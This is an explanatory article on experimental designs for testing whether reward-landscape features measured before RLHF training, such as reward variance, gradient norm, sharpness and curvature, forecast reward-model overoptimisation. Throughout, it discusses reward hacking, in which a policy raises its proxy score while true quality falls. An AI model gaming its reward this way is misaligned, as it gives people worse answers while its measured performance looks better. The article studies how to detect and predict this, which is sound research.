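# Experimental designs for testing whether reward-model landscape features forecast overoptimisation

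## What does it mean to forecast reward-model overoptimisation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to those comparisons, and they then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates what people want, so past some point, more training can keep raising the score while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and many also call it "reward hacking".

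A policy can be trained for longer against some reward models than others before reaching that point. Several researchers propose that this difference is related to the shape of the reward, meaning how flat, steep or rugged it is. If they are right, a measurement taken before training could help predict overoptimisation.

### Reward models, policies and optimisation

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually build one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source,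 and the annotator prefers the second answer.

The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities of preference:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to maximise the probability of the annotators' choices. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The raw scores of two reward models therefore can't be compared until they are on a common scale.

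The policy is the language model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces response y given prompt x. The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Policy-gradient methods change the weights to make responses that score above a baseline more likely and the rest less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits each update by clipping the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) includes the response itself in that average and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the rewards for that prompt.

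To say how far any of this has moved the policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely give. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.19 nats at n = 2 and about 6 nats at n = 1,000. Developers commonly limit the divergence with either a penalty in the training objective or a fixed cap, called the KL budget.

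### How proxy and gold reward come apart

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up. The gold reward is the score treated as the truth, which in real use is people's considered judgement. Measuring gold reward throughout a training run would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They then optimised against smaller proxy models with best-of-n and with PPO. In both cases the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

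In one of their examples, longer answers are always better in the preference data. The reward model learns to score length highly, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. *Overoptimisation* is the regime in which gold reward is falling. The proxy–gold gap, which is proxy reward minus gold reward on a common scale, opens earlier. If the proxy were gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring responses would partly mean choosing those with high noise. Gold reward would then rise more slowly than proxy reward but never fall. Forecasting the gap is therefore different from forecasting the peak in gold reward, and a researcher has to say which is being forecast.

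The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports work showing that a rise and then a decline in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and related methods. The curve's proportions vary, and the position of its peak depends on the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

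### What a forecast would be good for

In practice, a developer training a policy sees the proxy reward but not the gold reward, as in the set-up of Aouad and colleagues, and the proxy curve still looks healthy when the gold reward peaks. Running the training to check for overoptimisation takes a lot of compute, and without gold labels the developer still could not tell whether it had occurred. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, using models of at most 4 billion parameters. The runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, or roughly 28 each. A developer choosing among twenty candidate reward models for a much larger policy cannot test them this way.

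A usable forecast would let the developer discard the worst candidates, set a tighter KL budget for a doubtful one, or collect more comparisons before training. Landscape features are attractive for this purpose because most of them can be computed from the proxy and the initial policy alone, without gold labels. Testing the forecast does require a gold reward, because the researcher has to compare the predicted gap with the actual one.

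### Three surfaces called a landscape

"Landscape" is a metaphor for a function of many inputs, where the input is a position and the output is a height. RLHF researchers use the term for three different functions, and flatness in one does not by itself imply flatness in another.

The term "reward landscape" is best kept for the expected proxy reward as a function of the policy's parameters:

J(θ) = the average of r(x, y) over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

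Each position in this landscape is one setting of all the policy's weights, and the reward model stays fixed. A small change to the weights changes the height because the policy then gives different responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this landscape with a KL penalty added. They prove that if a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the responses a policy is likely to give, the landscape is flat, however accurately the reward model ranks those responses. They also show that the same reward model can produce a flat landscape for one language model and a steep one for another. The landscape's features therefore depend on both the reward model and the policy.

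Another surface is the reward as a function of the response, with all weights frozen. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, study image generators, so each position on this surface is an image. Their sharpness measure is the drop in score when the pixels shift by a small fixed amount in the worst direction. A "small shift" has a plain meaning for images but not for text, because changing one word can reverse an answer and rewriting every word can leave its meaning intact. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connect flatness in the policy's weights to flatness over responses. However, their proof assumes continuous responses drawn from a Gaussian policy, and they acknowledge that a suitable distance is hard to define for language models.

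Another landscape is the loss that developers minimise when they fit the reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a function of the reward model's weights, summing errors on the preference data and adding a regularising term. Developers look for low points on this landscape, whereas policy training looks for high expected reward. The formula does not include a policy, and in the standard pipeline the reward model is fitted before policy training starts. Researchers in supervised learning have long associated flat minima of a training loss with better generalisation. That gives some reason to think a reward model from a flat minimum might hold up better, but this flatness describes the loss used to fit the reward model rather than the reward landscape on which the policy is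 optimised.

The notation is easy to confuse because Casper and colleagues write θ for the policy's weights and φ for the reward model's, while Ackermann and colleagues do the reverse. It is safer to check which model's weights changed in each result.

### Forecasting, monitoring and intervening

A relationship between sharpness and overoptimisation could mean that sharpness measured before training forecasts overoptimisation, that sharpness measured during training reveals it as it happens, or that flattening the surface reduces it. These claims are logically independent, and much of the existing evidence bears on the last two.

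A forecast can use only information available before the first update. Deng and colleagues state this rule most clearly. The forecaster may sample from the initial policy and learn from other completed runs, but sees no updates, checkpoints or trajectories from the run being forecast. Under that rule, they fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would reach half of sampled responses in eight unseen training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across recipes was 0.85. The rate of hacking before training did not by itself determine onset, since some policies that hardly hacked at the start reached that threshold sooner than policies that hacked more. These results are good evidence that forecasting is possible in at least one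 setting, but they provide no evidence that landscape features can forecast overoptimisation, because the simulator tracks the frequencies of behaviours in coding tasks and does not measure the landscape's shape.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a forecast closer to ordinary reward models. They estimate two coefficients from a few hundred items, each rated by several people, and predict the gain in human-judged quality at a KL divergence d as A√d + Bd. A reflects how well proxy and human ratings agree, and B reflects how the gain begins to bend. The predictions held up on held-out items, but only for d up to 0.10 nats, which even best-of-2 exceeds. The method describes only the start of optimisation and doesn't predict the peak in human-judged quality. It also needs human ratings, which a landscape feature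 is supposed to make unnecessary.

Monitoring is less demanding than forecasting, because the measurement may come from the middle of the run and only has to change before the damage is serious. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, track the share of the policy's responses that are statistical outliers in the reward model's internal representation, and use it to decide when to stop. Kim and Sim tracked sharpness during fine-tuning and found correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with two other reward models used as proxies for human preference. Correlations like these are not strong support for a forecast, because almost everything drifts in one direction within a single run, so sharpness, KL divergence and step count may all correlate with falling quality. To show convincingly that a signal is useful for monitoring, a study needs many runs,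 a count of false alarms, and a comparison with KL divergence and step count, which are easier to compute. Testing a forecast requires a different measurement, taken at step zero.

Testing an intervention requires training the same starting policy against the same proxy, with and without the change, and comparing gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. In one experiment, a half-billion-parameter model learned grade-school mathematics from a language-model judge that it could fool. True accuracy was 20.7% with no safeguard, 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with the gradient penalty. This sizeable effect supports using the method, but the comparison doesn't show whether steepness at the start would have identified the runs that went wrong, because the penalty acts throughout training and may help for reasons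 unrelated to the initial landscape. Conversely, a feature could forecast overoptimisation well even if changing it did nothing to prevent it. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy might have maxima that are flat but wrong, in which case monitoring the gradient would be misleading.

### The question as a regression

The forecasting claim can be put as an equation:

gap_i = a + b · feature_i + c · controls_i + error_i

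Each i is one trained proxy. The feature is a number, such as sharpness or reward variance, measured at the initial policy before any optimisation. The outcome is the realised divergence of the proxy reward from the gold reward, for instance the gap between them once the policy has reached a set KL budget. This is distinct from the KL divergence, which measures the amount of optimisation. The controls are factors already known to matter, such as the proxy's size and the amount of preference data. The claim holds if adding the feature to the controls improves predictions for proxies not used to fit the equation.

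Each proxy counts as one observation, because everything measured on it shares its peculiarities. Twenty proxies, each scored on 500 prompts at 100 checkpoints, therefore yield a million numbers but only twenty observations. Extra training runs with new random seeds don't add observations, but they make each outcome more reliable. This matters because outcomes can be noisy. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, they missed by 23.5% on average. The initial policy should stay the same across proxies, since changing it changes the feature.

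Among landscape studies, the one by Razin and colleagues is closest to this design. They measured reward variance at the initial policy for six reward models, then trained the same policy with each. Over the first epoch of training, the variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward and 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. These correlations concern how quickly reward rises at the start, not how far gold reward later falls.

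## Which features of a reward landscape can be measured before training?

A developer who has a proxy reward model and an initial policy, with weights θ₀, can compute all the features below before the first training update. Most describe J(θ), the expected proxy reward, at or near θ₀. They differ considerably in how much compute they need, and some change with factors unrelated to the proxy.

### Reward variance at the initial policy

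For one prompt x, the reward variance is

V(x) = the average of (r(x, y) − m(x))² over responses y drawn from π₀(· | x)

where m(x) is the average reward for that prompt. To estimate it, a researcher samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, computes the variance prompt by prompt and averages the results.

Suppose six responses to one prompt score 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Their mean is 3, and the squared deviations from it (4, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 9) add up to 16. Dividing by five rather than six, to correct for having estimated the mean from the same scores, gives a variance of 3.2. Razin and colleagues note that the variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. The fifteen pairs here have an average squared difference of 6.4, half of which is again 3.2. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores,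 variance depends on how far apart they are. If the highest score were 12 instead of 6, the ranking would stay the same but the variance would rise to 16.4.

Reward variance takes the least compute to measure, because it needs only sampling and scoring. Six responses to a single prompt give a poor estimate, because the standard error is about 63% of the variance if the rewards are normally distributed. Averaging over 500 prompts with similar variances cuts that to about 3%. That is precise enough for most comparisons in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, whose five conventionally trained proxies ranged from 0.314 to 0.630 on a common scale, but it could not reliably separate the top two, at 0.616 and 0.630.

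The variance also depends on how the policy generates text. A lower sampling temperature makes the policy favour its most likely words, which usually makes its responses more similar and lowers the variance.

### The norm of the policy gradient

The gradient of J lists how fast the expected reward changes with each of the policy's weights:

∇J(θ) = the average of (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

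Here b(x) is a baseline, typically the average reward for that prompt. The gradient norm, ‖∇J(θ₀)‖, is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries, and measures the landscape's slope in its steepest direction. Once the responses exist, computing the gradient takes little extra time. In mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on eight GPUs, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step on average and the policy update took 0.06 seconds.

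The gradient norm partly measures the same thing as reward variance, because low variance makes the landscape flat. But high variance doesn't guarantee a large gradient. A KL penalty doesn't change the gradient at θ₀, because the divergence from the initial policy is at its minimum there.

Sampling noise makes the estimated gradient norm too large. The expected squared norm of an estimate from N responses is the true squared norm plus the total noise variance divided by N. If the true squared norm is 1 and the noise variance is 1,000, a batch of 256 independent responses gives about 4.9 on average, most of it noise. A researcher can remove this bias by splitting the responses into two independent halves with separate baselines, computing a gradient from each half, and taking the dot product of the two gradients. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the noise terms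 in the dot product average to zero.

Gradient estimates can need very large samples. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) used a million environment steps for each gradient when mapping the reward surfaces of 27 standard reinforcement-learning environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Training software commonly clips gradients to a maximum norm, so gradients have to be measured before clipping.

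### Sharpness in the policy's weights

Sharpness is the fall in expected reward under a small perturbation. Ackermann and colleagues estimate it by adding random changes ε₁ to ε₃₂ to the weights and recording the worst result:

S(θ) = the largest of J(θ) − J(θ + ε_i), for i = 1 to 32

They computed this at checkpoints during training, but the same calculation works at θ₀. They do not state the perturbation size, so anyone repeating the measurement has to choose one.

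Each perturbed policy needs its own responses, because reusing the original responses and scores unchanged would give the original average and a sharpness of zero. An alternative that takes less compute is to reweight each old response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. When Ackermann and colleagues tried this for small steps along the gradient, the ratios ran from about 0.6 to 1.4, close enough to 1 for the method to be practical. Larger perturbations spread the ratios out until a few responses dominate the average.

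When the perturbation size ρ is small, sharpness measures different properties depending on whether the weights are perturbed in random directions or in the worst-case direction. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) derive these properties for training losses in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, and the algebra carries over to rewards with the sign reversed. The average drop in reward over random directions is proportional to ρ² times the trace of the curvature matrix. The worst-case drop is proportional to ρ times the gradient norm, unless the weights are at an optimum, where it is proportional to ρ² times the largest curvature. An initial policy is normally far from an optimum of the proxy reward, so worst-case sharpness measured at a small radius before training is nearly the same feature as the gradient norm.

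Sampling 32 random directions comes closer to measuring the average case than the worst case. In a model with a billion weights, typically only about 1/32,000 of a random direction's length lies along the gradient, so random sampling almost never finds the steepest descent. Finding it requires a search, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that theirs usually converged within about 20 gradient steps.

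The result also depends on which layers the researcher perturbs. Ackermann and colleagues perturbed weights as part of their training method but left the embedding and output layers alone. In a comparison with one random seed, perturbing every layer lowered the win rate from 58.4% to 49.1% at one setting. They suspect that changes to the embeddings have an outsized effect. A sharpness score that includes the embedding and output layers may mostly reflect those layers.

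### Sharpness in the response

Kim and Sim perturb the generated image instead of the weights:

S₁ = the average of r(x) − min r(x + ε), with ‖ε‖ no larger than ρ

Here x is the image, not a prompt. The method approximates the minimum by moving the image a distance ρ against the gradient of the reward with respect to the pixels, then scoring it again. This takes two scores and one gradient per image. For small ρ, the drop in reward is close to ρ times the size of that gradient.

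They also report that one step correlated better with generalisation than several steps did, which is a good reason to use one step when repeating their experiment. But in a test of forecasting, picking the estimator that correlates best with the outcome gives the feature an unfair advantage, unless the choice is based on separate data.

Text can't be changed by such small amounts, but a researcher could perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the reward model. The perturbed embeddings would usually match no actual sequence of words, so a large drop in reward might occur at inputs that no policy could produce.

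### Curvature

The gradient gives the slope, and the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which the slope changes. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction that curves upward most sharply, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Researchers usually compute both for a loss, so for a reward it is natural to treat −J as the loss. The curvatures are all zero or positive at a minimum of the loss, but some may be negative at θ₀, and strong curvatures of opposite sign can then cancel to give a trace near zero.

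A large model's Hessian is too big to store, so the standard methods multiply it by one vector at a time. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* that even this is impractical for language models, because finding the largest eigenvalue can take hundreds of such products and fast attention software often lacks the second derivatives they require. Most earlier studies therefore stopped at around 10 million parameters.

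Their alternative, critical sharpness, looks only along the direction of the next training update:

λ_c = 2 / η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size at which the loss increases

They found η_c by doubling or halving the step size until they had bracketed it, then repeatedly halving the interval. The method took five or six forward passes, and they used it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the loss is roughly quadratic and the update follows the gradient, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one.

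These savings would be smaller for a reward landscape. A forward pass gives the loss on a fixed text, but estimating an expected reward requires new responses at every step size, and noise can make a rise look like a fall. The proxy reward may also keep rising far from θ₀, which would take the search well outside the region where a quadratic fits well.

Estimating the curvature along the gradient from two gradients takes less compute. Ackermann and colleagues compute one gradient at the current weights and another after a small step along the first, then divide the difference by the step size. The result approximates the Hessian times the gradient, from which the curvature follows directly.

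*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes a simpler estimator of the trace, which averages the increase in loss over Gaussian perturbations of the weights and divides it by the perturbation variance σ². This approaches half the trace as σ shrinks. At larger σ it is a separate feature, and the paper reports that the finite-σ version and the small-σ limit can differ substantially in how well they explain generalisation.

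Curvature at θ₀ does depend on the KL penalty, unlike the gradient, so a researcher has to say whether J includes it.

### Ruggedness along a slice

A landscape can rise on average but dip along the way. To check for dips, a researcher chooses a direction d and computes J(θ₀ + t·d) at evenly spaced values of t. The resulting curve is a one-dimensional slice of the landscape.

One measure of the curve's ruggedness is the number of local extrema, which are points higher or lower than both neighbours. Another is the autocorrelation length, which is the number of grid steps the curve must be shifted before its correlation with the original falls below a threshold such as 1/e (about 0.37). A smooth curve has a long autocorrelation length. Both measures depend on the grid spacing. A steady slope also lengthens the autocorrelation, so it is sensible to subtract the slope first.

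The direction d also needs to be scaled, because a random change that is trivial for a layer with large weights may be destructive for one with small weights. Sullivan and colleagues use filter normalisation, a technique from earlier work on loss landscapes. A filter is a group of weights that produces one output of a layer. For each filter, the random numbers in d are rescaled so that their combined size matches that of the network's weights in that filter.

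They also took slices along the policy gradient, where reward often changed much faster than in random directions. On these slices, they defined a "cliff" as a fall in reward of at least half within a normalised distance of 0.04 that also covered at least a quarter of the reward range seen across all the checkpoints for that environment.

Brief training runs from 12 checkpoints with cliffs and 12 without tested whether the cliffs were artefacts of plotting. The runs used PPO and A2C, a policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping. With one group of settings, A2C lost 4% of its reward at checkpoints with cliffs and gained 2.3% at those without, while PPO's reward barely changed at either kind. The cliffs were evidently real, but whether they reduced reward depended on the optimiser.

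Judging plots by eye is less reliable. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) compared agents that controlled a simulated body in different ways. Two agents had very similar-looking loss surfaces, yet one performed significantly better. The loss and reward surfaces also looked very different, so a plot of one is a poor guide to the other.

### Reward scale

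Multiplying all of a proxy's scores by 10 does not change their ranking. The six rewards in the earlier example become 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 60, with a mean of 30. The squared deviations add up to 1,600, so the variance is 320 instead of 3.2. In general, multiplying rewards by a positive number c multiplies the variance by c².

| Feature | Main cost | Effect of multiplying rewards by c |
|---|---|---|
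| Reward variance | Sampling and scoring responses | Multiplied by c² |
| Gradient norm | The same, plus a backward pass | Multiplied by c |
| Sharpness in the weights | New responses for every perturbation | Multiplied by c |
| Sharpness in the response | Two scores and one gradient per response | Multiplied by c |
| Hessian eigenvalue or trace | Many Hessian products or perturbations | Multiplied by c |
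| Extrema count, autocorrelation length | New responses at every grid point | None, unless a threshold is in reward units |

The usual remedy is to divide each proxy's scores by their standard deviation on a reference set. If the standard deviation is 2 for the original proxy, it is 20 for the rescaled one, and after the division both have a variance of 0.8 on the example prompt.

The choice of reference set for normalisation can make reward variance useless for comparing proxies. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation over the initial policy's own responses sets every variance to 1. Pooling the responses to all prompts makes the result depend on how much average scores differ between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine because it compares responses only within a prompt. Suppose two proxies both have a variance of 3.2 within prompts, but the variance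 of average scores between prompts is 0 for one and 28.8 for the other. After pooled normalisation their reward variances are 1.0 and 0.1, although they separate responses equally well. It is safer to divide by the typical spread within prompts on a fixed set of responses from several other models.

Normalisation also discards the proxy's raw reward scale, which is worth recording as a separate variable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a proxy with a larger scale makes more confident predictions. With a fixed KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving the penalty. GRPO, however, cancels the scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

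### Equivalent networks with different sharpness

Two sets of weights can give a network exactly the same outputs but different sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks with rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output the same but changes the gradient and the Hessian. At any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, a suitable α can make the largest curvature as large as one likes.

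In the smallest example, a network multiplies its input by w₁, applies the rectifier and multiplies by w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs. Subtracting 0.1 from w₂ lowers the output by 10% in the first version and reduces it to zero in the second.

One response was to perturb each weight in proportion to its size, an approach that *ASAM* (2021) calls adaptive sharpness. A 10% cut to w₂ then lowers the output by 10% in both versions. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this approach also handles the main rescalings possible in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's outputs, and Andriushchenko and colleagues compare models only within a single loss surface.

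Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, argue that transformers have symmetries besides rescaling that complicate measuring sharpness. Attention depends on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the output unchanged. Because this can mix weights together, correcting each weight separately can't account for it. The paper redefines sharpness so that equivalent networks count as a single point. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) takes the same approach for small networks, since a loss is always flat in directions that leave the network's function unchanged.

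Even after correcting for these symmetries, it is unclear whether flatter minima generalise better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that regularised models often reached sharper minima yet generalised better. It attributes sharpness to the complexity of the learned function.

The problem is less serious for forecasting overoptimisation than in this debate. If every proxy trains the same initial policy, all the measurements start from the same weights θ₀, so no proxy looks sharper merely because its policy has different coordinates. The coordinates can still affect the ranking of proxies, because rescaling one part of the policy changes the measured steepness most for proxies whose reward depends on that part. The problem is as serious as in this debate when a study compares different policies or measures the flatness of each reward model's own training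 loss.

A partial solution is to scale each random perturbation by its effect on behaviour, for example until the KL divergence between the perturbed and initial policies is 0.01 nats. As Dinh and colleagues note, KL divergence does not depend on how a model is parameterised. Perturbation sizes would therefore be comparable across policies, although the directions would still depend on the parameterisation.

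### Noise that looks like ruggedness

Measurement noise can make a perfectly flat slice look extremely rugged, whether ruggedness is measured by counting local extrema or by autocorrelation. Suppose a researcher measures such a slice at 31 points, with independent noise at each. Any interior point has a two-in-three chance of being higher or lower than both its neighbours, so the curve will have about 19 local extrema on average. Its autocorrelation will be close to zero after one step.

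Noise varies widely between real surfaces. Sullivan and colleagues ran at least 200,000 environment steps at each point. The average standard error was 0.26% of the mean reward for a simulated humanoid and 65% for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, so spikes on that game's surface could easily be due to chance.

Taking the worst of 32 perturbations has a similar bias, because the largest of 32 independent normal errors averages about two standard errors above zero. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and each perturbed policy generates 400 responses, the standard error is 0.05, and a flat landscape would have a measured sharpness of about 0.10. With 8 perturbations it would be about 0.07, so scores based on different numbers of perturbations aren't comparable.

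Researchers can measure the noise floor by running the whole procedure with perturbations of size zero. They draw 32 fresh batches from the unchanged policy, and the "sharpness" computed from these batches is the noise floor. For slices, they can measure the same slice twice with new responses and keep only the peaks and dips that appear both times.

Repeat measurements also show whether a feature can distinguish between proxies. If a researcher measures every proxy twice, with different prompts and responses, the correlation between the two sets of values is the feature's reliability. Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between the feature and later overoptimisation would appear as about 0.57, even if the outcome were measured perfectly.

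Using a single initial policy keeps the computation for this repetition manageable. Random perturbations don't depend on the proxy, so a researcher can generate the responses once and score them with every proxy. For θ₀ and 32 perturbed policies, with 500 prompts and 8 responses per prompt from each policy, the study needs 132,000 responses regardless of the number of proxies. Sharing responses also makes comparisons between proxies more precise, because an unusual batch affects them all together. Responses can't be shared this way for slices along the gradient, since each proxy has its own gradient.

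### What to fix in advance

These choices let researchers search, perhaps unintentionally, for a version of a feature that happens to fit the results. Six features, three perturbation sizes and two normalisations make 36 versions. Even if none were related to overoptimisation, about two would pass a 5% significance test on average. Researchers therefore have to record their choices before anyone sees a gold reward curve.

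The record should give the perturbation radius and its units, the layers perturbed, and how the directions are drawn. Measurements at small and large radii can capture different properties, so two or three radii are better than one, provided the study reports all of them and names one as the main test.

The prompts should come from the same distribution as the training prompts, because a proxy may separate responses well on one kind of question and hardly at all on another. Every proxy should get the same prompts, with a second set held back for measuring reliability. The sampling temperature and maximum response length should be held fixed too, since both change which responses the policy produces.

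A pilot study can set the number of responses to sample. The researcher measures the feature on a few proxies that won't be in the main experiment, and samples more responses until the noise floor is well below the differences between the proxies. If that takes more computation than a short training run, the feature is much less useful in practice.

Experimenters need to specify the reference set and exact formula for normalising reward scores, and apply the normalisation before computing any feature. They should then train the policy on the same normalised scores, so that the features describe the landscape the policy optimises.

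## Why might the shape of the landscape predict divergence from the gold reward?

Two theories give some reason to expect a connection between landscape features and overoptimisation. Ackermann and colleagues argue that sharp maxima of the expected reward are a sign of errors in the proxy, while Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the landscape is flat at the initial policy. The theories don't conflict, because one is about the proxy's accuracy where training ends and the other is about the speed of training early on. Neither directly links a measurement at θ₀ to the later proxy–gold gap.

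### Sharp maxima as a sign of errors

If two responses are almost the same, people should value them almost equally. A proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about the difference between them. Ackermann and colleagues build on this idea in two propositions. The first links the policy's weights to its responses, and the second links those responses to the proxy's errors.

A "sharp pair" is two responses at most δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. A maximum of the landscape is flat if no weight change up to a fixed size lowers the expected proxy reward by more than ℓ. Proposition 3.3 shows that a policy at a flat maximum rarely produces sharp pairs. The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space and the policy as a mean response plus Gaussian noise Z with a fixed covariance. It also assumes that small weight changes can move the mean response in every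 direction and that the proxy's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance.

Suppose the permitted weight changes can move the mean response by up to D. The proxy's slope at the mean response is then at most

G = ℓ/D + βD/2 + β · (the average size of Z)

and the probability that two sampled responses form a sharp pair is at most

2 · P(‖Z‖ > R), where R = (K/δ − G)/β

Within a distance R of the mean response, the proxy is never steeper than K/δ, so the proxy rewards of two responses there that are δ apart can't differ by more than K. A sharp pair therefore needs at least one response from outside that region.

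For a one-dimensional response, take β = 1, D = 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, K = 1 and δ = 0.5. If ℓ = 0.1, G is about 0.53 and R is about 1.47, or nearly 15 standard deviations of the noise, so sharp pairs are practically impossible. If ℓ = 0.8, G is about 1.93 and R is only 0.07, and the bound rises to 97%, which is too weak to be informative.

The landscape can also look flat because of the policy. If changes to the weights barely alter the responses, the expected reward barely falls, however steep the proxy is. D is then small, which makes ℓ/D large even when ℓ is small. The flatness term also matters less than it appears to from the formula. At an exact maximum for a single prompt, the assumptions imply that the expected reward has no slope in the mean response, so the first two terms of G could be dropped. They matter when training stops before reaching a maximum, or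 when one set of weights is a compromise between many prompts.

Proposition 3.4 connects sharp pairs to errors. It assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that the true rewards of two responses differ by at most L times the distance between them. The true rewards of a sharp pair therefore differ by at most Lδ. If K is larger than Lδ, every sharp pair is a proxy error, and

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair)

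The excess loss is the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss minus that of the true reward, on pairs of responses from the current policy. With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, σ(K) is 0.881 and σ(Lδ) is 0.622, and the factor in front of the probability is about 0.13. If one pair in ten is sharp, the proxy's excess loss is at least 0.013. A proxy that gives every response the same score has a total loss of 0.693, so the guaranteed excess loss is small even when sharp pairs are common.

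### What a flat maximum does not rule out

Proposition 3.4 shows that sharp pairs imply errors, but it gives only a lower bound on the error, so a proxy without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a proxy that gives every response the same score has no sharp pairs and no information about quality. More realistically, a proxy might add 0.01 points for each extra word. Two responses of similar length would get similar scores, yet a policy could gain three points by adding 300 words that don't improve the response. Ackermann and colleagues' warning about maxima that are flat but wrong reflects this gap in the argument, although they saw no such case in their experiments.

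The argument also holds only if the true reward is smooth under some measure of distance between responses, which is easier to find for images than for text. Kim and Sim compare reward hacking in image generators to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models generalise best where the reward is flat around the image.

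"17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 409" differ by one character, but only the first is correct, so a good reward model's score should change sharply between them. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a space that captures meaning, such as the language model's internal representations, but note that the true reward in reasoning tasks may be non-zero only for one exact answer. Sharpness is therefore better evidence of error for tasks like summarisation, where quality changes gradually, than for arithmetic.

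Even a low excess loss doesn't guarantee a small proxy–gold gap. Suppose a policy has learned to give the same worthless response every time because the proxy scores it highly. Any two sampled responses are identical, so neither the proxy nor the gold reward ranks one above the other, and the excess loss is zero. The gap may still be enormous, because it depends on how the policy's responses compare with those it gave before training, and pairs drawn from the current policy don't include those earlier responses.

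Both propositions concern the policy that training arrives at, but a forecaster can measure the landscape only around the initial policy, θ₀. A forecast therefore needs the further assumption that a proxy steep around θ₀ also tends to have sharp maxima elsewhere. That may be true of some families of reward models, for instance if too little data makes a proxy erratic everywhere, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

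### Why low reward variance makes training slow

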